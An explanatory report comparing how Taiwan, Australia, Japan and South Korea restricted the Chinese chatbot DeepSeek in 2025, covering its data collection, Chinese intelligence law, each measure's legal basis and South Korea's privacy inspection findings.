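# Government restrictions on DeepSeek in Taiwan, South Korea, Australia and Japan, 2025

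## What DeepSeek collected and what the four governments restricted

In early 2025, four Asia-Pacific governments responded to concerns about what might happen to data that users typed into DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems, and Japan issued guidance to its ministries. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), asked the company to withdraw its app from app stores during an inspection. New users there could not download the app from 15 February to 28 April, but existing users could keep using it.

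Headlines tended to call all of these measures bans, and specialists have done the same. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the regulatory response around the world, lists Australia, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan under "government device bans". A government-device ban keeps a product off official systems and devices but does not restrict private use. Taiwan and Australia imposed bans of this kind, as did South Korea on 6 February, when its government blocked the chatbot on official devices (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). Nine days later, South Korea's PIPC took a separate measure, suspending downloads for the general public but leaving the website open. Japan's guidance was neither a device ban nor a download suspension. None of the four measures stopped private citizens from opening DeepSeek's website at home.

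A Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In December 2024 the company announced V3, a large language model (the kind of system that generates a chatbot's answers), and said the computing for its training had cost just under $6 million, far less than American competitors were spending. It announced R1 on 20 January 2025, according to the Italian professional news site QuotidianoPiù (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous year. Within days the app was at the top of Apple's download chart in the United States. On 27 January shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, a loss of nearly $589 billion in market value. Christakis and Raj give 27 January as R1's release date, but the model had come out a week earlier.

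### How a user's text reaches the model

DeepSeek's models are separate from its chatbot. The company publishes its models' parameters, known as open weights, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. The DeepSeek service is the chatbot that the company offers through its app and website. People can therefore use R1 in several ways, which differ in who receives their questions.

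Most people use DeepSeek through its app or website, so the text they enter goes straight to the company. According to an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, European users' data flows directly to servers in China without going through a European office. It also describes the Chinese company as the sole controller, the legal term for the party that decides why and how to process personal data. This description also applies outside Europe, since the company's general privacy policy names Hangzhou DeepSeek as the provider too.

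Developers can also build a DeepSeek model into their own products through a programming interface (API). Their software sends the user's text to DeepSeek's computers and gets the answer back, so DeepSeek receives the text even though the user may see only the developer's brand. DeepSeek (2025) excluded these users from its privacy policy of 14 February 2025 and left the developer, as controller, to tell them what happens to their information.

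Because the model's weights are open, a third party can run it on its own servers. The search company Perplexity did this with R1 and claimed to host it in American and European data centres. If so, the user's questions go to Perplexity rather than DeepSeek. Users can also run the model locally, and some versions are small enough for a laptop. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, told WIRED that people who do this can use the model privately, without their data going to DeepSeek (Burgess and Newman, 2025, *DeepSeek Sends US User Data To China, Blanks On Tiananmen Square Queries*).

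DeepSeek receives data when people use its app, website or API, but not when they run its models locally or through a third-party host. Its privacy policy covers only the data the company receives.

### The privacy policy at launch

DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time of R1's release was dated 5 December 2024. It divided the information DeepSeek collects into what users provide, what the company records automatically and what it obtains from other sources.

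Users gave DeepSeek account details, such as their email address, phone number, date of birth and username, and everything they put into the chatbot, including "text or audio input, prompt, uploaded files, feedback, chat history". Its privacy policy also listed data collected automatically, including the device and operating system, IP address, crash reports, cookies and, more unusually, "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which Burgess and Newman note is more common in software built for character-based languages. DeepSeek later told the PIPC that it had never collected keystroke data. The company could also receive information from Apple or Google when a user signed in through them, and from advertisers, who might supply hashed email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to match users with their behaviour elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive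 online user data* quotes the relevant passage, which extends to "your activities on other websites and apps or in stores".

DeepSeek reserved the right to use this material to train and improve its technology, and to share it within its corporate group and with law enforcement agencies and public authorities. It would keep the material for as long as necessary for a broad range of purposes.

Ahmed (2025), a lecturer in computing and security at Edith Cowan University in Australia, judged DeepSeek's data collection broadly similar to that of ChatGPT and Claude, and its sharing and retention clauses fairly standard for online services. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) makes the same comparison for the volume of data collected. In Ahmed's account, DeepSeek differed because it is in China and subject to Chinese law. Under its own policy, the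 company kept the data "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China".

That sentence seems to predate the revision of 14 February 2025, although the IAPP analysis says that the December 2024 version did not state where data was stored and that the revision added this. Burgess and Newman quoted the sentence in January. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, also cited the privacy policy in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the order that blocked the service in Italy, to support its finding that DeepSeek kept the data in China. DeepSeek kept the sentence in February and added a section for European users. The version that DeepSeek (2026) published a year later still names the Hangzhou company as controller.

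Outsiders also examined what the website did, since a privacy policy is only the company's own account. Burgess and Newman found that the site appeared to send data to Baidu, the Chinese search company, possibly for web analytics, and to Volces, a Chinese internet infrastructure firm. In early February, Fortune (2025) carried a report that security researchers had deciphered heavily obfuscated code on the web login page and found connections to infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States. According to the researchers, the code could send some login information there, though this is weaker evidence than a record of data arriving.

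### Legal exposure

Storage in China matters to governments mainly because a company's home state could compel it to hand over data it holds. The statute people usually cite is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which took effect on 28 June of that year.

The argument relies mainly on two articles of China's National Intelligence Law. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates Article 7 as requiring any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". They must also protect any secrets of intelligence work that they know of, which suggests that a company could not freely disclose a request from an intelligence agency. Article 14 allows these agencies, when acting lawfully, to demand that the organisations or citizens concerned "provide needed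 support, assistance, and cooperation".

Article 16 also lets officials question people and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and premises. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces dismissal, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner points out that the drafters did not define "intelligence" or "obstruct", so it is unclear whether merely refusing to help would count as obstruction. He also finds no stated right to refuse, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also concludes that citizens have a duty to cooperate.

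The text can also be read more narrowly. The duty in Article 7 applies "according to law", which could bring in limits from other Chinese statutes. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 gives people a right to report agencies that exceed their powers. Article 11 tells the agencies to collect intelligence on acts with a foreign connection that endanger China's security, and an ordinary user's chat history would not obviously qualify. Tanner also notes that the drafters removed "enterprises" from an earlier list of those who must assist, although "organizations" remained and could well include companies.

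A company cannot rely on these limits against the agency making the demand. Tanner reports that one corporate security specialist worried that officials could simply arrive at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and ask for technical help. It seems reasonable to treat data that DeepSeek holds in China as within reach of the Chinese state. But the law gives agencies only the power to ask, which is not evidence that any agency has asked DeepSeek for anything. It also gives them no access to text that a user typed into a copy of R1 on their own laptop.

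### The four measures compared

| | Taiwan | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date (2025)** | By early February | 4 February | 3 and 6 February | 15 February to 28 April |
| **Issuing body** | Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) | Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs | Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC); a secretariat linked to the Digital Agency | PIPC |
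| **Legal form** | Warning that applies standing rules of 2019 | Mandatory direction | Information notice; office communication | Removal by the company at the regulator's request |
| **Who is bound** | Public bodies; critical infrastructure operators through their supervising ministries | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Nobody by the PPC notice; ministries received the guidance | DeepSeek |
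| **What is covered** | "DeepSeek AI products" | Access, use and installation of products, applications and web services on government systems and devices | Use of the service; use of generative AI at work | New downloads of the app |
| **Status at end of 2026** | No end date in the notice; not known to have changed | Still listed in August 2026; no revocation known | Not known to have changed | Suspension ended 28 April 2025 |

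The Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA)'s *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* has a prohibition in its title, but in the text the ministry advises agencies and critical infrastructure operators to "restrict" use. The measure is binding because MODA classed DeepSeek as a product that endangers national cybersecurity under principles issued in 2019 by the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Those principles apply to central and local government, public schools, state-owned enterprises, administrative corporations and public venues that the state has outsourced. The Taiwanese measure therefore covers a wider range of institutions than the Australian one.

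Australia's restriction has the clearest legal basis. It was issued under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules, which let the head of the Home Affairs department issue directions that the head of each entity must follow. The department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) called the direction on DeepSeek mandatory, and entities had to remove any copies they found and prevent new ones. The direction binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, meaning departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government, as AFP reported in *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025). It does not cover state governments, though Victoria issued its own guideline in response. The direction is still on the department's list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, alongside an October 2025 direction that sets a general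 technology standard for government entities. The *Australia* entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures lists no revocation date.

Japan's PPC, which is separate from the similarly named Korean regulator, only provided information. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* relays the PPC's statement that DeepSeek publishes its privacy policy only in Chinese and English, that it stores the data it collects on a server in China, and that Chinese law applies to that data. The guidance on official use of DeepSeek and other generative AI followed three days later.

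The measures also cover some ways of using the model more fully than others. South Korea blocked only app store downloads, and only for new users. The PPC's notice concerns data that DeepSeek acquires through its own service, so it does not apply to a copy of R1 that someone else hosts. The Taiwanese and Australian restrictions use the word "products", which plainly includes the app, and Australia's also mentions web services. It is less certain whether "products" includes downloaded weights on a ministry's own server. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* goes further than the federal summary by covering anything supplied "directly or indirectly" by DeepSeek. On a plain reading, that could include R1 on an American company's servers, even though no data would go to DeepSeek.

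## Why Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems, and Japan advised caution

Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from official systems as a precaution. They argued that officials type sensitive text into chatbots, that DeepSeek sends this text to China, and that the Chinese government can compel the company to disclose it. Since a government cannot take back text that another state has read, they reasoned, it should keep the product out without waiting for proof of harm. Neither government presented evidence that DeepSeek had passed anyone's data to the Chinese state.

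Taiwan's cabinet already had guidelines that forbade officials from giving any generative AI confidential information, personal data or anything else not authorised for release. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) cited them when it announced its ban on DeepSeek. Officials who followed the guidelines would give DeepSeek little sensitive information, so the ban mainly guards against those who forget the rules or misjudge what is sensitive.

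DeepSeek's own privacy policy supports the second premise, since it places the data in China. MODA went a little further, listing both "cross-border transmission" and "information leakage" among its concerns in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times. The privacy policy confirms the transmission, but MODA gave no example of a leak.

The third premise depends on Chinese law, mainly the National Intelligence Law. Australia's direction warned of the data's exposure to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Extrajudicial directions are orders given without a court. CyberCX, an Australian security company, had gone further the week before the ban, judging it "almost certain" that DeepSeek, its models and its user data were subject to Chinese government direction and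 control. The argument requires only the weaker Australian claim that such orders are possible.

### Taiwan

MODA announced its measure on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. Its wording left some doubt about how strict the rule was, and the Taipei Times reported both that departments "should not use" the service and that they were "not allowed to" use it. The cabinet removed that doubt on 3 February, when Premier Cho Jung-tai prohibited all government agencies from using DeepSeek. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) described this as a toughening of the earlier wording.

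Cho's reasons were broader than MODA's. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that he was concerned about ideological censorship, bias in the model's training and possible copyright breaches in how DeepSeek had acquired its data. TVBS News' *Premier Cho cites security risks in AI service ban* (2025) adds that he called data uploads to China an unresolved risk that could violate privacy. Only this last concern is part of the security argument, since the others would also apply to a copy of the model with no internet connection.

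The cabinet allowed public universities and research institutions to use DeepSeek if they obtained approval. Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of the National Science and Technology Council, recommended that they download the model and run it offline on single computers that held no personal data. Running it offline prevents any transfer of data to China but does not address censorship or bias, so the cabinet's main concern about researchers' use seems to have been where the data went.

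MODA listed the bodies covered by the ban but gave no specifics on enforcement, as Chin noted in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*. Lee Yen-hsiu, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, argued that the 2019 principles behind the ban were so broad that they could harm academic research and student learning. The principles do cover public schools, which supports her argument, but the research exemption partly answers it. Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party wanted more caution. One of them, Lin Chun-hsien, said that Taiwan should move faster than other countries because Beijing threatened it more. On 6 February the cabinet met again and called for strict precautions. Chuang and Ke presented this as an extension to critical infrastructure in *Taiwan extends cybersecurity shield to critical infrastructures after DeepSeek AI ban*,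 but MODA's original statement had already included critical infrastructure operators.

Taiwan had restricted Chinese technology well before DeepSeek appeared. Yuan Ze University's information technology guidance cites a letter from the cabinet's secretary-general, dated 18 December 2020, that prohibits using or buying hardware, software and services made by mainland Chinese companies. Officials applying such a rule do not have to find a fault in DeepSeek before excluding it. An agency that needs a banned product and has no alternative must explain why, then get approval from its own chief information security officer, from the one at its superior agency, and finally from MODA. It must also take extra security measures until it replaces the product.

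Official testing came after the ban. On 10 February the digital minister, Yennun Huang, said the ban would continue, while his ministry asked the National Institute of Cyber Security to assess DeepSeek's vulnerabilities and its tendency to produce misinformation (TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025)). Huang also urged employees not to put sensitive data into cloud chatbots such as ChatGPT, so he evidently saw a risk in American services too, though he did not ban them.

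Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau (NSB), published the results of a larger inspection in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek and four other Chinese AI apps, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, against 15 indicators from MODA's security standard for mobile apps, including personal data collection, excessive permissions and data sharing. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek violated eight indicators, the fewest of the five apps, while Tongyi violated eleven. Common problems included requests for location data, the collection of screenshots and mandatory privacy terms that the inspectors considered unreasonable.

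The NSB also checked what the models wrote, using ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. It found that the models tended to adopt China's official position on Taiwan and avoided certain words. It also found that they could, under some circumstances, run commands on someone else's computer (remote code execution). The NSB repeated the argument that Chinese companies are legally obliged to turn over user data to the authorities.

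These results give Taiwan's case some technical support that it lacked in February. They show that the app collected more data than the inspectors considered acceptable, but they do not trace any data to the Chinese state. The reported scores cover only Chinese apps, so it is hard to know how ChatGPT or Gemini would have done on the same test.

Officials and the press then disagreed about what the rules covered. In its report on the inspection, the Taipei Times wrote that the public sector had banned DeepSeek but not the other four apps. Three days later Isabel Hou, a deputy digital minister, told legislators that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI applications (Taipei Times, 2025). The most likely explanation is that MODA had named only DeepSeek, while the 2020 letter already covered Chinese products generally. Asked about a nationwide ban, Hou called it an option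 to consider within the government's legal powers.

By then the legislature had given the general rule a firmer basis. On 29 August 2025 it amended the Cyber Security Management Act to prohibit government agencies from downloading, installing or using products that could endanger national security, unless the relevant authorities specifically approve them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the definition of such products covers those from "enemy forces" or groups they control. The definition therefore depends on who supplies a product, regardless of how it handles users' data. The amended Act took effect on 1 December 2025, according to the text reproduced in Taipei City Government's *資通安全管理法* (2025). The Act's definition of a government agency excludes military and intelligence bodies.

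The Act treats critical infrastructure operators and state-owned enterprises differently from government agencies. The cabinet's draft imposed a prohibition on agencies but let the ministry that supervises an industry choose whether to restrict or prohibit a product there, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' slides, *「資通安全管理法修正草案」說明* (2024). The draft allowed exceptions in both cases where work required the product and no alternative existed. New regulations also set out how these bodies submit doubtful products for review, as the lawyers Tseng, Chen and Kai (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

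### Australia

Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025 on the evening of 4 February, on the advice of national security and intelligence agencies. She had determined that DeepSeek's products, applications and web services posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". Her grounds were DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to a foreign government's orders. The second ground would apply to any company that a foreign state could direct in the same way.

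Agencies had to start finding and removing DeepSeek the next day, according to Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices*. The direction covered bodies including the Australian Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology, HR Career reported. Such directions do not bind government-owned corporations such as the broadcaster ABC, the broadband company NBN Co or Australia Post, as iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* explains. Many federal corporations have since blocked DeepSeek anyway, according to Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026).

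The minister for home affairs, Tony Burke, said the government would "not hesitate to act" when its agencies identified a national security risk, and the government encouraged all Australians to review companies' privacy policies (The New Daily (2025)). *Albanese Government Bans Chinese AI App DeepSeek on Commonwealth Devices* quotes him describing the approach as "country-agnostic", a claim that critics of the bans dispute.

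An Australian government agency could seek an exemption only for national security or regulatory functions, including compliance and law enforcement. For example, an agency might seek one so that an investigator could examine the app, but it could not keep the app just because staff found it useful.

New South Wales blocked the app on government devices a few days before the federal direction, and other states followed with their own versions:

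- Western Australia gave its agencies until 19 February to report their compliance. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) states that its position does not extend to other AI products.
- South Australia repeated the federal wording and required exemptions to have a time limit. It also told agencies that let staff use personal devices for official data to assess the risk of DeepSeek on those devices.
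- In Tasmania the premier issued a direction under the state's own protective security framework, citing advice from intelligence and security agencies, as the Tasmanian Government told its staff.
- The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025) replaced separate policies on DeepSeek and TikTok with a single list. Its exemption is looser than the federal one, since an agency can authorise any legitimate business use after a risk assessment.

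The Victorian Government requires exempt agencies to run DeepSeek on a separate device with no access to official or classified information. Staff must use an approved or generic email account, include only publicly available information in prompts, and keep the device away from sensitive conversations. These precautions are based on the assumption that DeepSeek may receive anything the user types and perhaps other information.

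Victoria and South Australia exempt some locally run models from their bans. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) exempts open-source language models if "the entire codebase is available for inspection", the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken appropriate precautions. Victoria uses the same definition. The exemption fits the security argument, because a local model need not send anything to China. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's own models qualify, since open weights are arguably not an entire codebase.

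Foster's department had used the same power against TikTok in April 2023. That direction restricted one app on government devices, whereas the DeepSeek direction covered all the company's products and web services. The TikTok direction also had a wider exemption, which let an agency's chief security officer approve the app for any "legitimate business reason" if safeguards were in place. A communications team could therefore make a better case for TikTok than for DeepSeek.

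On 21 February 2025, seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, the department ordered agencies to remove products from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. It cited a risk of "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", as quoted in GovTech Review's *Kaspersky products banned from government systems and devices* (2025). In 2015, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had engaged Kaspersky as its information security provider, according to Startup Daily. The Kaspersky ban gives Burke's claim some support, because it targeted a company from a country other than China. But Australia regards both Russia and China as security threats, so the ban does not show how it would treat a similar product from an ally.

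Foster told a Senate hearing that the two bans built on earlier directions. In July 2024 she had ordered Australian agencies to look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence when buying technology, and to take stock of the vulnerable systems they managed.

In October 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs moved from separate product bans towards a common system. Direction 004-2025, issued on 22 October, requires agencies to follow the Commonwealth Technology Standard, which includes a Deny List of products they must remove and keep off their systems. Agencies had until 31 October to do this for products already listed and must do the same for later additions, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). They also had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a policy on sharing risk assessments through the department. Exemptions are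 possible for legitimate business reasons, such as law enforcement.

iTnews reported at the time that the department had made only three entries on the list public: TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky. It described the DeepSeek entry as an AI product built on the company's open-source language model, which might suggest that the ban covered more than the chatbot. However, this is a journalist's paraphrase, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs still summarises the original direction in terms of "DeepSeek products, applications and web services".

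A dispute in late 2026 showed why that wording matters. Trellis Data, a Canberra company with defence contracts, released a model called Agentaus 1 and advertised it as "sovereign". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tested the model and found that some of its answers on politically sensitive subjects matched DeepSeek's almost exactly. Max Balafoutis, an analyst at the institute, argued that Trellis Data had probably built Agentaus 1 on a DeepSeek model. Trellis Data did not comment on that claim, but told Information Age that one of its models reused DeepSeek's open-source tokeniser, the tool that breaks text into pieces for a model to process. It said its national security clients used a different model that had never included the tokeniser.

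Agentaus 1 runs on Australian servers, so the argument about data going to China does not apply to it. Balafoutis was worried about using a Chinese model in sensitive systems. The reasons Foster gave in February 2025 concerned data collection and orders from a foreign government, and they do not settle whether a product containing DeepSeek components should count as a DeepSeek product.

### Japan

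Japan's government had much the same information about where DeepSeek stored its data but did not prohibit the service. Its privacy regulator, the PPC, issued a notice on 3 February that left people to decide whether to use DeepSeek.

On 6 February a secretariat linked to Japan's Digital Agency, which leads the government's IT work, told ministries in a memo to consult the agency and the national cybersecurity centre before using DeepSeek or other generative AI at work. Ministries had already agreed in 2023 not to enter confidential information into chatbots offered on standard terms of service, so the memo mainly added a check to an existing rule.

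The memo did not ban DeepSeek or require ministries to search their devices for the app and delete it, as Australian agencies had to. Some press reports called it a restriction, and it may have worked like one in practice, since a cautious official might use another chatbot rather than ask two agencies for advice.

Japan's Digital Agency issued fuller rules in May 2025 in a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, and revised them in 2026. Under the guideline, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer and assesses the risks of a proposed use. It sets out a procedure for choosing systems, whereas Australia's Deny List names products that agencies must remove.

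Several large Japanese companies were stricter than their government. Toyota, SoftBank and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a major defence contractor, barred employees from using DeepSeek at work.

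## How South Korea suspended downloads, what it found and why it let the app return

South Korea's ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers for security reasons. On public use of the app, the PIPC took the position that a foreign service may operate in the country if it obeys the Personal Information Protection Act. The commission therefore looked for specific breaches of that law and asked DeepSeek to correct them.

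### The ministries and the intelligence service

South Korea's foreign affairs, defence and trade ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on 5 February 2025, and the ministries for unification, agriculture, health and the environment had done the same by the next morning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs Blocks Access to Chinese DeepSeek*. The defence ministry's block applied only to internet-connected PCs used for military work, as Asia Business Daily's *'Deep Seek Alert' Security-Related Departments Move to Block* explains, while the trade ministry restricted access on all its PCs.

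The ministries said they blocked DeepSeek because confidential information might leak through generative AI. The unification ministry had already barred staff from entering sensitive information into any such tool, at the request of the interior ministry and the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency (Asia Business Daily's *'Deep Seek Alert' Security Departments Including Foreign Affairs, Defense, and Unification Blocked*). AFP linked the blocks to DeepSeek's failure to answer written questions from the PIPC, but the PIPC had sent those questions only on 31 January and expected a reply to take about two weeks.

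On 9 February the NIS published a warning based on its own technical check of DeepSeek. Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* reports that the agency found that DeepSeek, unlike other generative AI services, collected keyboard input patterns that could identify a person and could communicate with the servers of Chinese companies, so chat records might go there. The NIS also objected to unrestricted sharing of personal information with advertisers. It warned of the legal risk that the company could give data stored in China to the Chinese government on request, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*.

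The agency also tested the chatbot's answers. When asked in Korean where kimchi came from, DeepSeek described it as a food that embodied Korean culture and history, but when asked in Chinese, it said kimchi came from China. The difference may matter to an intelligence service worried about propaganda, but it is irrelevant to the PIPC's question of whether a company has handled personal data lawfully.

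### From the first inquiry to the suspension

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January. In its letter of 31 January, the PIPC asked the company's headquarters who was responsible for processing personal data, what data the company collected and why, how the company collected, used and stored it, and whether it shared that data. Without waiting for the answer, the PIPC reviewed DeepSeek's privacy policy and terms of use, and set up a test environment with specialist institutions to analyse the traffic the service generated, as described in Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*.

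At a briefing on 7 February, the PIPC advised people to use DeepSeek cautiously. It said it had not opened an official investigation because it had not yet confirmed any specific danger. It was trying to reach the company through a Korean-Chinese privacy cooperation centre in Beijing and through diplomats, and had begun consulting the British, French and Irish privacy regulators.

DeepSeek appointed the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee as its agent in South Korea on 10 February. It then admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law when it launched its service worldwide, and offered to cooperate. By this time the PIPC had found in its own tests that user information was going to ByteDance, and it judged that DeepSeek's privacy policy did not properly disclose which other companies received data.

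The PIPC expected the corrections to take time, so it recommended that DeepSeek withdraw the app while making them. DeepSeek accepted, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. The PIPC announced this on Monday 17 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed*.

The PIPC therefore did not impose the download suspension. Nam Seok, the PIPC official in charge of investigations, insisted in April that his agency had issued no formal decision and that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*). That is legally accurate but understates the regulator's influence. In late March the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, had said that downloads could resume only after both sides agreed that preparations were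 sufficient. DeepSeek, which had just admitted to neglecting the law and wanted to stay in the market, had good reason to follow the regulator's advice.

Nam said existing users kept their access because the company had no suitable way to deal with copies people had already downloaded, and because blocking an internet service was difficult. The PIPC asked these users not to type personal information into the chatbot until it had finished its inspection.

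Ko was more relaxed about the models. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025), he says companies' use of open-source AI models should be encouraged, provided that agencies watch for security problems. DeepSeek's models are among the best-known open-source models, so his concern was evidently with the service and how it handled data.

### What the inspection found

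The PIPC adopted the results of its preliminary inspection on 23 April and announced them the next day. The year before, it had taken about five months to inspect six providers of large language models. The PIPC based its findings on its own technical analysis and on documents about overseas transfers that DeepSeek supplied during the inspection, so they are better supported than the earlier findings of outside researchers, who had only the website's code and traffic to analyze.

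DeepSeek had sent Korean users' personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Nam acknowledged that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but he told reporters that DeepSeek was at fault because it "failed to inform users or obtain permission", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

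Korean law generally requires a company to give users detailed notice and get their consent, or provide equivalent safeguards, before transferring their data abroad. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes this rule and how the regulator enforced it in earlier cases. In July 2024 the PIPC fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing Korean shoppers' details to sellers abroad without disclosure. In January 2025 it announced fines of 8.3 billion won in a case about the Korean payment company Kakao Pay, which had sent the data of 40 million users to the Chinese company Alipay. The rule covers DeepSeek's data transfers to its American recipient as well as to its Chinese ones.

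#### Volcano Engine

The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts, along with information about their devices, networks and apps, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January, WIRED had reported that DeepSeek's website appeared to be sending data to a firm it called Volces, which seems to be the same business.

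DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers. It said it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface and user experience. It also said that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity with operations unrelated to ByteDance's, and promised that the data would be used only to run and improve the service, not for marketing.

The PIPC answered that none of these purposes required sending what users had typed. This seems right for most of what DeepSeek described, since a company can usually diagnose a fault in an app from device and network data without the user's questions. The point about separate legal entities may reassure people who worry about TikTok, but it does not excuse DeepSeek under the consent rule, because users had a right to know that another company was receiving their data, whoever owned that company.

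DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, according to RFA, Korea JoongAng Daily and a Reuters report that cites the PIPC's statement and appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. Asia Business Daily's account of the briefing gives the date as 10 March. If April is correct, prompts from existing users probably kept reaching Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks after the download suspension began.

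The findings are evidence that DeepSeek shared users' prompts with a Chinese cloud company without disclosing it. They do not establish whether the data went any further or whether any Chinese authority ever asked for it.

#### How many people the transfers affected

RFA reports a PIPC estimate that DeepSeek may have improperly transferred the information of around 1.5 million users. The estimate appears to come from multiplying about 50,000 daily users by 30, for the month between the launch and the suspension.

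This counts someone who used DeepSeek every day for a month as thirty people. The number of people affected by the transfers lies somewhere between 50,000, if the same people came back each day, and 1.5 million, if nobody used the service on more than one day. The 1.5 million figure is therefore best read as an upper limit. When reporters asked Nam in February how many people had downloaded the app, he said the PIPC did not yet know.

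#### The other shortcomings

DeepSeek used what people typed to train and develop its models, as other AI companies did. Unlike its competitors, it gave users no way to refuse, and it did not explain the practice well in its terms or privacy policy. It added an opt-out on 17 March, after the PIPC raised the matter.

DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but did not check users' ages at registration. It introduced an age check during the inspection. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and left out details that Korean law requires: how the company destroys personal data, what security measures it takes, and whom to contact about data protection. DeepSeek submitted a revised policy on 28 March. It also fixed several security weaknesses that the foreign press had reported.

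#### The dispute over keystrokes

The NIS's claim that DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns was a natural one to make, since the company's own privacy policy listed them.

DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never collected this information in any country. It said it had written the clause while still designing the service, before settling what data to collect. It has since removed the clause.

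The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither side published the evidence to settle the matter. The NIS described its work as a technical verification, but it may have taken this point from the privacy policy. The PIPC's findings give DeepSeek's version some support, since their description of the data sent to Volcano Engine covers device, network and app information and prompts but does not mention keystroke patterns. DeepSeek could still have collected those patterns itself. The NIS's claim about communication with Chinese companies' servers is better supported, because the PIPC confirmed it and DeepSeek admitted it.

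### How the recommendations worked, and the app's return

The PIPC issued corrective recommendations, which it uses for clear violations of the law, and improvement recommendations, which it uses when a violation is uncertain but a company should still do better.

A corrective recommendation is not binding when the PIPC issues it. The company has 10 days to accept. If it accepts, the law treats it as having received a corrective order, and it must report within 60 days on what it has done. If DeepSeek had refused, the PIPC might have opened a formal investigation or taken other measures, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025). The PIPC also planned to check DeepSeek's progress at least twice.

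| What the PIPC asked for | Type | Position on 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A legal basis for cross-border transfers | Corrective | New policy disclosed four recipients and let users refuse |
| Immediate deletion of prompts sent to Volcano Engine | Corrective | New transfers had stopped; PIPC had not verified deletion |
| A privacy policy in Korean | Corrective | Published |
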